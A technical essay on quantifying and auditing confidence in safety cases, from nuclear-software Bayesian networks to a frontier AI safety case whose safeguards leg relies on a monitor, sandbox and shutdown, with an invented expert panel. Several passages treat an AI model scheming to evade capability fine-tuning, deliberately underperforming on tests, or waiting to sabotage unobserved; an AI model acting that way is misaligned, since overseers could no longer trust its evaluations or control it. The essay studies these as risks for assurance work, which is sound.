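Without failure records or an accepted checklist, software assessors weighed the designers' reputation, the quality of the documents and the results of reviews, and reached a verdict mostly in their heads. In the 1990s, researchers at City University in London tried to model that reasoning as a Bayesian network. In *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998) hoped to make the hidden argument "visible, communicable and auditable". One of the team, P.-J. Courtois, worked for AV Nuclear, a Belgian organisation that assessed nuclear plants.

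Their network has 28 variables and covers only the early part of a project, up to the specification of the computer system. An assessor would normally observe 15 of the variables, such as the number of similar systems the designers had already licensed. The network then computes probabilities for those she can't observe, including whether the specification is adequate for safety.

The expert first had to fill in a table of probabilities for each variable. The hardest table was for the performance of the design process, which depends on five other variables: the quality of the requirements, the designers' past competence, the complexity of the problem, the adequacy of resources and the benefit of following design guidelines. The first three have three possible states each and the other two have two, so there are 108 combinations. For each combination, the expert had to divide the probability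 among "unsatisfactory", "OK" and "good". This takes two numbers, so the full table needed 216.

He supplied only some of them. He ranked the five influences by importance and filled in the 27 combinations of the top three, assuming that resources were adequate and the guidelines helpful. That took 54 numbers, which he adjusted by eye until the trends looked right. The team then agreed on rules for the other two influences. For example, if the designers' past competence was low, neither resources nor guidelines would make any difference.

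A formula turned the rules into numbers. It multiplies the probabilities of "OK" and "good" by 1 − k and adds the probability this removes to "unsatisfactory". Suppose the expert had given 0.2 to "unsatisfactory", 0.5 to "OK" and 0.3 to "good" for a complex problem and designers of average competence. If resources are inadequate, k is 0.4 and the probabilities become 0.52, 0.30 and 0.18. The rules supplied 162 of the 216 numbers in this way. Littlewood and colleagues call this way of moving probability toward "unsatisfactory" somewhat arbitrary.

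Littlewood and colleagues acknowledged that an expert who has always relied on intuition does not at first know explicitly how he believes the variables depend on one another. He may give a precise number only because the method requires one, when he would have accepted a range of others. They doubted that several experts would agree on such a detailed specification, and they called the result a first, unvalidated version. They also worried about tunnel vision, in which an assessor overlooks important evidence because the network has no variable for it.

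An auditor could still look up any entry in the network, change it and see how much the conclusion moved. She could also enter imaginary evidence and ask the expert whether he agreed with the result. But she could not tell whether an entry recorded a belief he already held or one he formed to fill a cell, and she had little real-world data to test his probabilities against. Littlewood and colleagues contrast this with medicine, where large databases make such networks much less dependent on unaided experts.

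### One conditional probability in a two-leg network

The smaller network in Littlewood and Wright has six variables and needs 12 parameters in the case they study, where the software passes every test and the proof succeeds. They chose the parameter values themselves to explore how the network behaves, so their work shows what an expert would have to estimate, but not that anyone could estimate it.

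In one version, the claim is that the software fails less than once in a thousand demands. The specification has an 80% chance of being correct, and if it is correct, the proof never passes faulty software. The software also passes all 4,602 tests. All the remaining doubt comes from the 20% chance that the specification is wrong. In that case, the testing leg helps only if its oracle, which judges whether each test run passed, is right.

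| Chance that the oracle is wrong if the specification is wrong | Doubt in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0002 |
| 20% | 0.024 |
| 50% | 0.055 |
| 100% | 0.098 |

Littlewood and Wright report the first and last rows, and their formula gives the other two. The doubt changes by a factor of more than 400 when only one conditional probability varies and the test results stay the same. Doubt in the oracle when the specification is right has no effect here. An assessor who had elicited only separate doubts in the specification and the oracle would therefore have missed the conditional probability that changes the result.

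In another version, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong, which gives a phi of about 0.38. The doubt in the claim is 0.12 with the proof leg alone, 0.074 with the testing leg alone, and 0.062 with both, so adding the proof to the testing barely helps. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the legs were independent, would give 0.009.

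A perfect test record can even lower an expert's confidence. With one set of parameters, Littlewood and Wright's expert starts 99.6% confident in the claim, but her confidence falls to 67% after she sees 17,921 tests without a failure. The record could mean that the software is reliable or that the oracle doesn't notice failures, and her doubt in the oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. Littlewood and Wright searched numerically for examples like this, so it may not describe any real expert. But a reviewer who sees a long run of clean capability tests faces the same ambiguity, because the AI model may lack the ability or the tests may be unable to reveal it.

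The auditor is better off with these 12 parameters than with the 28 variables, because she can question an expert about all 12 in an afternoon. Each parameter also describes something identifiable, such as the chance that a proof passes faulty software.

### Confidence rules for assurance cases

Building a network takes effort and skill, and must be repeated for each case. Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety cases and similar arguments, uses simple arithmetic instead. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and try to defeat it with objections. They assign probabilities only after it survives, starting with the lowest claims, which rest directly on evidence, and combining the probabilities step by step up to the top claim.

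The original method offered two rules for combining the subclaims that support a claim. The product rule multiplies the confidence in each subclaim. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts in each, and the doubt in the claim can be no greater than this total if the subclaims together guarantee the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both rules lower confidence at every step, so a large argument always ends with a very low figure, and neither takes much account of how the argument is built.

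They now ask how the subclaims relate to one another. Their example has three subclaims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Relationship between the subclaims | Rule | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional probabilities | 0.761 |
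| Each covers an equal part of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| Each covers a different share of the risk | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| All address the same concerns | Largest | 0.9 |
| Diverse, with independent doubts | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The doubt in the claim ranges from 0.003 to 0.45, a factor of 150, partly because of dependence and partly because of whether the claim needs every subclaim or could rest on one. An auditor should therefore settle which row applies before she argues about the inputs. She can do that by reading the argument, without knowing whether 0.85 is right.

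For alternative legs, Bloomfield and Rushby add a condition, called a sideclaim, that the legs are diverse enough. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis gives 90%. If the doubts are independent, the two together give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90% confidence in the sideclaim to get 89.5%, and comment that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. But 89.5% is less than testing gives alone. Multiplying this way assumes the legs give no confidence if they aren't diverse, when testing would still give 95%. Allowing for that gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

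Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network where subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways. They illustrate it with a version of the specification-and-oracle example, and admit that its probabilities were "plucked from the air". They still think the exercise is useful because it makes people consider these dependencies.

Auditors can also test a rule by changing its inputs. In a NASA study, Graydon and Holloway tested 12 proposed methods for computing confidence this way. In one published example, a system is safe if engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the computed confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using Assurance 2.0 would have rejected such an argument as unsound before computing anything,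 and that their own rule would have given 0.009%. This kind of test doesn't require knowing the true probabilities, so it is one of the few checks on a confidence rule that an outsider can carry out alone.

### A trial on a frontier AI safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyberattacks, using the two original rules. They worked through one small branch, whose main claim is that if a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days of detection, and the developer removes the model within one day of the update.

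Seven parts of the branch need a probability. Each of the three subclaims needs one for how well its evidence supports it and one for a side condition, such as whether a rehearsal of the shutdown resembled a real emergency. The seventh is for the condition that the three steps follow without delay. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the evidence, along with values for the conditions. The product rule gives a confidence of 0.2 in the branch. The other rule gives 0 because the doubts add up to more than 1.

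They also worked backward from a target of 95% confidence in the branch. If all seven parts are equally certain, each needs 99.3% confidence. The two rules give almost the same result here, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95 and seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely difficult to achieve, and the branch is a small piece of a full safety case.

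The 99.3% target for each part also depends on how the seven doubts are related. If they always came true together, 95% confidence in each part would be enough, which allows seven times as much doubt. Barrett and colleagues point out that the monitoring, the updates and the shutdown may rely on the same budget, people and research. To that extent, the 99.3% target is stricter than necessary, though a flaw in the shared team would also raise the doubt in every part.

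The sum of the doubts is a valid upper limit on the doubt in the claim, however the doubts depend on each other. Barrett and colleagues wrongly list independence among the assumptions of the sum-of-doubts rule, and they write that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent. It is actually exact when the doubts are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can be true at once. Independent doubts can be true together, so their sum overstates the doubt in the claim. The error doesn't affect the 99.3%, but it could lead a reader to abandon the rule because a single team stands behind several subclaims. In that situation the product may be wrong, but the sum is still a valid upper limit.

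Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the branch in their later report. With the side conditions included, the three subclaims have confidence of 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to 21.8%. They argue that this figure is exact because the subclaims are already conditional. For example, the update subclaim says that the update happens within five days of an attack being detected. But that condition concerns a single detected attack. The calculation needs the probability that staff would update on time given that monitoring detects every attack within a day. Someone who learned that the monitoring was that good would probably think better of the whole organisation, and so be more confident that staff would update on time. Unless the 81% already allows for this, the product is still an approximation, and probably too low.

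### Fifty simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the probabilities reproducible. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final estimate gave more weight to copies whose estimates had changed least from round to round.

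They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions had all appeared after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters and gave less extreme probabilities. Calibration alone is a weak test. If 40% of the events had happened, a forecaster who said 40% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed, though the difference could be due to chance.

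Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters, or specific objections to the inability argument. The panel gave each of seven defeaters between a 62% and 73% chance of holding up, including that evaluators might bias tasks under pressure and that serious attacks might stay undisclosed. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around the fine-tuning meant to reveal their abilities. Across ten runs of the procedure, the answers had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

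The panel is easier to audit than any human one because Barrett and colleagues published the script, so outsiders can rerun it. But similar answers from repeated runs show that the procedure is stable, and are only weak evidence that the 19% is right. All 50 experts are the same model. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the panel would be about as informative as 1.1 independent experts.

Nobody asked the panel how the defeaters depend on one another, though the question could have been asked in the same session. The method that Barrett and colleagues propose for prioritizing which defeaters to investigate assumes that they are independent. If they are, the panel's figures imply a 0.03% chance that none of the eight holds up. If they are as dependent as the figures allow, the chance is 27%. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove most of the defeaters with further work, so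 neither number describes a finished safety case.

Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who assess safety cases for a living. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce the evidence for a claim to a single number, and others doubted the results. The one with a positive view had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on both starting and conditional probabilities.

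## What would an auditable elicitation look like?

An elicitation is auditable if an outsider can trace each number to a person, a question and a reason, check the arithmetic, and test the person's accuracy. Outsiders can rerun Barrett and colleagues' simulated panel but not a human reviewer, so the organizers of a human panel have to record the process as it happens.

### What an auditor needs

In his 1991 book, Cooke set out four principles that a method of combining expert judgments must satisfy to count as scientific. Scrutability means competent reviewers can inspect all the data, including the experts' names and answers, and reproduce the results. Empirical control means analysts test the experts' numbers against facts. Neutrality means the method encourages experts to say what they really think, and fairness means nobody judges the experts before processing their answers.

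Scrutability lets an auditor trace and recompute the numbers, and empirical control lets her test the reviewers who gave them. But the numbers may not show a breach of neutrality or fairness. If a developer told its reviewers that a joint doubt above 2% would delay a launch, an auditor could trace every answer and still miss the pressure. The record therefore also has to include what the developer told the reviewers and who chose them.

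Scrutability can also work against neutrality. A reviewer whose employer sells services to the developer may say 5% instead of 10% if she knows the developer will see her name beside the number. One compromise is to publish the panel members' names but label their answers only with letters, while a regulator or another independent body keeps the key that matches letters to names.

Cooke's idea of rational consensus also requires the group to agree on how to combine its judgments before anyone knows the result, though no member has to adopt that result as a personal belief. In a safety case, agreeing in advance would stop a developer from trying several combination rules and reporting the most favourable one. *Introducing structured expert judgement* adds that analysts should train the experts and not eliminate disagreements that rest on different plausible scientific views. An auditor therefore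 needs each expert's answers as well as the average.

Published studies often leave out details that an auditor would need. Werner and colleagues found 53 publications in which analysts had elicited dependence for a decision or risk analysis. For 37% of the case studies, the publication did not report how the analysts had combined the judgments. About a third reported only that there were several experts, without giving a clear number.

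The guides that analysts follow may be part of the reason. *Review of SEE guidelines* compares 16 guides to structured expert elicitation published between 1990 and 2018. Ten recommend documenting the combined judgments, five each expert's answers, two the experts' reasons, and only one the wording of the questions. Some guides may omit the wording because it seemed too obvious to mention, but an auditor can learn little from a number without reading the question it answers.

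### Who talks to whom

Four protocols dominate current practice, and they differ most in how much contact they allow between experts.

In the classical model, each expert answers the facilitator alone. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), an independent facilitator wrote calibration questions about past changes in food prices, and the experts gave him their estimates in confidence. For each future price change, they gave a lowest plausible, a highest plausible and a best value. The researchers treated the outer values as a 90% range and the best value as a median, and told the experts so beforehand. Without a record of that definition, an auditor could not tell whether "lowest plausible" meant a one-in-20 or a one-in-1,000 chance of a lower value.

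The Sheffield method (SHELF) brings the experts together in one workshop, in person or online. They first make individual judgments, then discuss them until they agree on a single distribution. Wilson and colleagues explain that this distribution represents the beliefs of an imaginary "rational impartial observer".

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts answer privately, see one another's answers, discuss them, and answer privately again. The analyst then combines the second answers. The IDEA guide recommends handing out background information between the rounds rather than before the first one.

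Delphi replaces the discussion with an anonymous exchange. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) includes a remote version. Each expert gives numbers and a written reason, reads the other experts' anonymized answers, and revises. The process usually ends after two or three rounds.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | Final number | What the guide recommends documenting |
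|---|---|---|---|
| Classical model | None required | Average, usually weighted by performance on seed questions | Depends on the case |
| Sheffield | Open discussion after individual answers | One distribution that the group agrees on | Experts' names, individual answers, agreed distribution |
| IDEA | Discussion between two rounds of private answers | Average of the second answers | Individual answers, procedure, average |
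| Delphi | Anonymous exchange of numbers and reasons | Equally weighted average | Procedure, average |

An auditor can't always tell from a protocol's name how the analyst combined the experts' answers. Wilson and colleagues write that IDEA panels most commonly use the classical model's weights, but *Review of SEE guidelines* lists IDEA's guide among those that recommend equal weights.

Open discussion can bring out facts that only one person knows, but Wilson and colleagues warn that a few vocal experts may dominate it and that others may defer to rank. A Sheffield panel also typically takes days to assess several quantities. Its agreed distribution is hard to trace because it represents the imaginary observer's view, which no member has to stand behind. Private second answers avoid this problem because each belongs to one expert. In Delphi, written reasons create a record without a note-taker,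 although experts can't question each other directly.

None of the four gives much help with dependence. Only the classical model's guide recommends both a separate method for eliciting it and training in what it means. The Sheffield guide offers a separate method as an option, and the review lists nothing on dependence for the guides to IDEA and EFSA's Delphi. A Sheffield panel could extend its method to two legs of a safety case by agreeing on the observer's doubt in the first leg, and then on the observer's doubt in the second, supposing that the first is false. Multiplying the two would give a joint doubt, but the record might not show whether the members had agreed about the dependence or compromised between different views.

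Yes-or-no claims about a single AI system are also difficult to elicit. The classical model's guide recommends asking for frequencies and advises against asking for probabilities, but one system in one deployment has no frequency. Wilson and colleagues show that Delphi can handle one-off events by having each expert give a single probability and then revise it.

The procedure below combines private answers and discussion from IDEA, written reasons from Delphi, and seed questions from the classical model. It also draws on research on dependence, and it is not an established standard. Its panel, evidence and numbers are invented.

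### Wording the legs and choosing the panel

The facilitator first words each leg as a prediction about a specific test, so that it is either true or false even if nobody runs the test. The safeguards leg might read, "If human experts use the model's account, access and tools to stage 200 attacks, the monitor, the sandbox and the on-call staff will stop at least 198 before they reach an outside machine." The inability leg might read, "An independent team with six months and permission to retrain the model will get it to break into the reference network in at most 5 of 100 attempts."

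Humans carry out the staged attacks because a safeguards leg that covered only the model's own attacks would be hard to interpret when the model can't attack. A reviewer could not easily state a separate doubt about such a leg.

The question sheet also has to describe the setting, because people otherwise imagine their own. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles retell an example from Einhorn and Hogarth in which a hammer hits a watch face and the glass breaks. Without further context, the hammer seems to be the cause. If the same thing happens during testing in a watch factory, people more often blame a defect in the glass. One reviewer might imagine the safeguards failing in a routine test and another during a real intrusion, and they would then be answering different questions when they state their conditional doubts.

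Guides to eliciting single quantities recommend a panel of five to ten experts. Only 15% of the dependence studies that Werner and colleagues reviewed clearly met that recommendation, and 22% used fewer than five. Two of the 16 guides suggest balancing insiders and outsiders, for instance by including at least two outsiders. Insiders know how the developer built the tests, and outsiders have less reason to defend them.

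Nobody on the panel should also decide whether to deploy the model. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles describe an arrangement in which experts have no responsibility for the resulting decision. Each reviewer declares financial interests and past work on the system. The facilitator records who nominated each reviewer, who declined, and who was removed and why, because a developer could skew the result by quietly dropping pessimists, without influencing anyone's answers.

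The invented panel has two employees of the developer and three outsiders, labelled A to E. Reviewer C works for an evaluation company that the developer pays, and she helped test an earlier version of the monitor. The record includes both facts.

### Causes first, then practice

Before anyone gives a number, each reviewer writes down facts that would make both legs false and facts that would make only one false. Howard called this stage the hardest part of eliciting probabilities, because people hold what they know in fragments and usually know more than they think. Werner's *Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty* (2018) develops a method in which experts map out scenarios and share their beliefs about dependence before they answer any quantitative questions. Werner applied his methods to British higher education, terrorism risk and antibiotic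 resistance.

The reviewers make their lists separately, because a diagram drawn by the whole group may reflect only the views of its most confident member. Walls and Quigley suggest asking each expert for a structure when this is a concern. The facilitator then merges the lists and notes who contributed each item.

Reviewer C lists two shared causes. A single contractor wrote both the capability tasks and the simulated attacks and may have used outdated hacking tools for both. The model also carried out the simulated attacks, so if it deliberately performed badly, it would have made itself look weak and the monitor look strong. She adds that a shortage of night staff would affect only the safeguards leg, and better retraining methods only the inability leg.

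Training comes next, starting with language. Words such as "if" and "given that" can lead people to think of causation or a sequence of events. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles note that some textbooks explain independence by saying that one thing "has no effect" on another, which invites the same mistake. The facilitator tells the panel that "suppose the safeguards leg is false" changes only what the reviewer knows, and does not mean that the safeguards failed first or caused anything.

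Practice with feedback should follow, since there is some evidence that it improves judgments of correlation. Weather forecasters who received frequent feedback on correlations became accurate at judging them. Reviewer C works through 12 sets of simulated cases for which the facilitator knows the right answers. She swaps the two conditional probabilities in two of the first six sets and in none of the last six. The record includes all 12 results.

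She also answers seed questions on dependence, such as how often two monitors missed the same recorded attack. The facilitator withholds the answers until the panel has finished, so that a reviewer who did badly on them doesn't lose confidence and copy the others.

### One reviewer's first answers

The analyst asks for single doubts before conditional ones. If the analyst skips the single doubts, each reviewer will base her conditional answers on unrecorded doubts, and the answers won't be comparable. Reviewer C answers four questions in writing, with unrelated questions between the last two.

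| Question | Answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| What is your doubt in the safeguards leg? | 0.10 | Few simulated attacks targeted the sandbox |
| What is your doubt in the inability leg? | 0.05 | The model failed the hardest tasks by a wide margin |
| Suppose the safeguards leg is false. What is your doubt in the inability leg? | 0.30 | Outdated tools could explain both |
| Suppose the inability leg is false. What is your doubt in the safeguards leg? | 0.20 | A model that could only just attack would be clumsy, and the monitor catches clumsy attacks |

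The facilitator checks whether her two conditional answers imply the same joint doubt. The third answer gives 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, but the fourth gives 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. To match 0.03, her fourth answer would have to be 0.60 instead of 0.20.

Her four answers can't all be right, but the arithmetic doesn't show which one is wrong.

| What may have happened | Correction | Joint doubt |
|---|---|---|
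| She was right about the inability leg | 0.20 becomes 0.60 | 0.03 |
| She was right about the safeguards leg | 0.30 becomes 0.10 | 0.01 |
| She swapped the two conditional questions | Swap them back and adjust for rounding | 0.015 to 0.02 |
| She was right about both, and a single doubt was wrong | For example, doubt in the inability leg becomes 0.15 | 0.03 |

EFSA's guide allows small adjustments if the analyst reports them back to the experts, but a threefold difference isn't small.

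The facilitator tells her that the two answers imply different joint doubts. He does not mention 0.60, because she might adopt his number as her own answer. He first checks whether she has swapped the questions, as she did in practice, by asking her to explain each one in her own words. She describes both correctly.

Her written reason shows that she answered the last question picturing clumsy attacks by the model, whereas the safeguards leg concerns attacks staged by human experts. After rereading the wording, she decides that if the inability leg is false, the most likely cause is outdated tools, and that these would also have made the simulated attacks too easy to stop. She raises that answer to 0.60 and leaves the others unchanged.

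As a check, the facilitator asks her to sort 1,000 imagined cases. She judges both legs false in 30, only the inability leg false in 20, only the safeguards leg false in 70 and neither false in 880. These counts match her revised answers. Had she been unable to choose between 0.20 and 0.60, the record would have included two values for the joint doubt, 0.01 and 0.03.

If the expert had not written down her reason, the conversation might have produced a coherent number without anyone noticing that she had misread the question. A recording of the conversation also lets an auditor judge whether the facilitator steered her.

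### Discussion and second answers

The facilitator labels the five sets of answers and reasons A to E, sends them to the whole panel, and then leads a discussion. The most junior reviewers speak first, so that they can't defer to what senior colleagues have said.

At this stage the facilitator asks for comparable cases as well as explanations, because causal stories can persuade people more than better comparisons do. In an experiment by Medin and colleagues, people found "bananas contain retinum, therefore monkeys do" more convincing than "mice contain retinum, therefore monkeys do". Monkeys eat bananas, but they are much more like mice. Similarly, a reviewer with a vivid account of how one flaw would defeat both legs may be more persuasive than a colleague who knows of ten comparable models in which only one leg failed.

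During the discussion, one of the developer's employees says that a second team rebuilt most of the simulated attacks with current tools after the contractor left. So that the panel can check this, the facilitator obtains the change history of the attack files, adds it to the evidence, and pauses the session until everyone has read it.

The reviewers then answer all the questions again in private. Reviewer C keeps her doubt in the inability leg at 0.05 because nobody rebuilt the capability tasks, but lowers her doubt in the safeguards leg to 0.08. Her conditional doubts fall to 0.25 for the inability leg and 0.40 for the safeguards leg. Both 0.08 × 0.25 and 0.05 × 0.40 give a joint doubt of 0.02.

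An auditor can compare the two rounds. Reviewer C changed her answers after seeing a document and explained why. If another reviewer had moved to the panel's average and written only "after hearing the others", that could be a sign of deference. An auditor who saw only the second round couldn't distinguish these two kinds of change.

### Scoring and combining

The panel fixed its combination rule before anyone answered. The rule drops any reviewer who does worse on the dependence seeds than someone who treats every pair as independent, and weights the rest equally. Suppose all five reviewers pass.

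| Reviewer | Doubt in safeguards leg | Doubt in inability leg | Doubt in safeguards leg if inability leg is false | Joint doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| Panel | 0.106 | 0.060 | 0.42 | 0.025 |

The panel's joint doubt is the average of the last column. Its conditional doubt is calculated as 0.025/0.060 = 0.42, because the average of the five conditional doubts, 0.44, would be inconsistent with the other figures.

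Reviewer B contributes almost half of the total. Without B, the joint doubt would be 0.016, so whether B passes the seed test matters more than any other reviewer's exact answers. This is a strong reason to set the rule in advance and to publish the results with each reviewer left out in turn.

The rainfall study shows how much a combination rule can matter. According to Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, it had eight experts, and measurements in Rotterdam gave a rank correlation of 0.62. On the questions about the 95th percentile, equal weights gave 0.26, while weights based on the experts' dependence scores gave 0.58. The weighted combination had the same score as the best single expert, so that person probably received all the weight. The researchers could identify the best expert only because they had the measurements. A safety panel will not have measurements for its two legs, so if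 its rule uses unequal weights, it should report the weighted and unweighted results side by side.

### The published record

The record for Reviewer C would hold the items below, and an outsider could check some of them much better than others.

| Item | What the record shows | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Both legs, the setting and all the questions | Whether a test could show that each leg is false |
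| Panel | Her employer's contract with the developer, her earlier work on the monitor, who nominated her | The declared interests, but not undeclared ones |
| Shared causes | One contractor, outdated tools, deliberate underperformance | Who wrote the tests and with which tools, given access to the files, but probably not whether the model underperformed on purpose |
| Practice and seeds | All her answers and the correct ones | Her scores |
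| First answers | 0.10, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.20, with reasons | That she gave them, but not that she believed them |
| Correction | 0.20 became 0.60, with the recording | The arithmetic, and whether the facilitator suggested a number |
| Second answers | 0.08, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.40, with reasons | The arithmetic, and the document that changed her mind |
| Joint doubt | 0.020 for her, 0.025 for the panel | The calculation, but not whether either figure is right |

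An outsider could therefore recompute every combined figure and confirm many of the facts behind the reviewers' reasons, but could not tell whether a reviewer had skewed their answers to please a client.

Some of the record may also be too dangerous to publish, because descriptions of the reference network, the simulated attacks and the sandbox's weak points could help an attacker. The developer could give the complete record to a regulator or appointed auditor and publish a version without those details. It could also publish a hash of the complete record, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. If it also publishes hashes of the question sheet and the combination rule before the first session, an auditor can later confirm that nobody rewrote them after seeing the answers.

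Even when the record is complete, someone needs to review it. Only three of the 16 guides in *Review of SEE guidelines* recommend external peer review of the process or the results. For a safety case, the panel could name the external reviewer before it starts and publish the reviewer's report with the record, including a list of any items that the developer refused to show.

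## Are the estimates worth having, or is a bound enough?

An auditable elicitation takes several experts' time and produces a number that may never be checkable. Some safety engineers would skip it and assume the worst about dependence, while others would not put confidence into numbers at all. To compare these positions, suppose a reviewer's doubt is 0.10 in the safeguards leg and 0.05 in the inability leg, and the decision-maker will tolerate a joint doubt of 0.02.

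### The case for an estimate

An analyst who multiplies the two doubts gets 0.005, a quarter of the tolerable level, and approves the model. He has assumed that the legs are independent, even if the safety case never mentions dependence. Few engineers would explicitly defend that assumption, and Bloomfield and Littlewood call it naive.

Suppose the reviewer says instead that the safeguards leg has a 30% chance of being false if the inability leg is false. Her probability that both are false is then 0.015, three times the analyst's figure. She may be wrong, but she has given a reason that others can challenge, and the analyst can test her on seed questions about dependence. She also had to look for shared causes before she answered. Someone who multiplies the doubts or assumes the worst has no reason to ask whether one contractor wrote both sets of tests.

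Expert estimates of dependence can be inaccurate. In the air-pollution study by Morales-Nápoles and colleagues, the average expert scored worse on dependence than someone who called every pair unrelated, although the panel's averaged answers scored better. Bloomfield and Littlewood, who favour quantifying confidence, still call assigning values to the parameters a "huge difficulty". If the reviewer's 0.015 could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the joint doubt could be anywhere from 0.0075 to 0.03. The tolerable level of 0.02 falls inside that range, so a careful estimate could still leave the decision open.

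### The case for a bound

The joint doubt can't exceed the smaller of the two doubts, so 0.05 is a safe figure however dependent the two legs are. Experts only have to judge each leg separately, and an auditor can check the reasoning in seconds.

Engineers have long reasoned in a similar way about single systems, by collecting evidence for a strong claim and then relying only on a weaker one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out when this is sound. Its main example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant, whose protection software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the wider plant then found that once in 1,000 would do, partly because engineers could make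 a stronger reliability claim for a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted the software on that basis. Some of the reasoning seems to have been that anyone reasonably confident in one in 10,000 could treat one in 1,000 as certain.

Bishop and colleagues' formula shows how much confidence that takes. Suppose an expert claims that the failure rate is below y, and her doubt in the claim is x. In the worst case, the rate is exactly y if she is right, and the system fails every time if she is wrong. The probability that it fails on the next demand is then at most

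x + y − xy

To justify treating the true rate as one in 1,000, an assessor needs 99.91% confidence in a claim that it is one in 10,000. With 99% confidence, which most people would call high, the formula gives about one in 100. Bishop and colleagues concede that a bound based only on prior beliefs is too conservative to be useful in practice.

The bound improves quickly as the system operates without failure. If the expert is 99% confident that the system fails less than once in 2,000 demands, the bound starts at 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure it is 0.00057, because a system that failed on nearly every demand would have failed by then. The bound never falls below her original claim of 0.0005 unless she also gives some probability that the system has no faults. The calculation assumes that the demands are typical of real use and that someone would have noticed any failure.

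AI developers can point to a lot of operation without disasters. This is direct evidence about the joint doubt, because the model does serious harm only if every leg is false. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident that fewer than one session in 10,000 ends in sabotage. Her upper bound on the chance of sabotage in the next session starts at about 5% and drops to about 0.012% after 1,000 clean sessions. That drop assumes that the model isn't waiting for a better opportunity and that successful sabotage would be noticed. Both assumptions fail in the situation that worries her most, and without them her bound is still about 5%.

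Always using the bound also discourages developers from building diverse legs. If the developer in the running example spends a year halving the doubt in the safeguards leg from 0.10 to 0.05, the bound on the joint doubt stays at 0.05. The developer gets no credit for that work, or for making the second leg as different as possible from the first.

An analyst also cannot apply one cautious assumption everywhere, because complete dependence is the worst case for alternative legs of an argument but the best case for subclaims that must all hold. Bishop and colleagues similarly warn that beliefs that are conservative for one measure of dependability will not generally be conservative for another.

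### The case for words

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, argued for scepticism about the published methods. They collected 12, tried to make them fail, and got implausible results from nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for building plausible variations.

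One method scores the evidence for and against each claim separately. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards, and the claim that engineers had dealt with all of them scored 0.80. When they supposed that the evidence about one hazard had collapsed, cutting that hazard's score from 0.80 to 0.05, the overall score fell only to 0.77. When they then relabelled the first 19 hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the overall score dropped to 0.08. Another method gives marks for having an independent person check the list of hazards and for having information about the staff's competence, whatever that information shows, so two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence could get top marks.

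In the hazard-list example described earlier, Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence in the list to 0.1%, not the 0.01% that Bloomfield and Rushby give in their reply. With the correct figure, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule would give 0.09% confidence instead of 0.009%.

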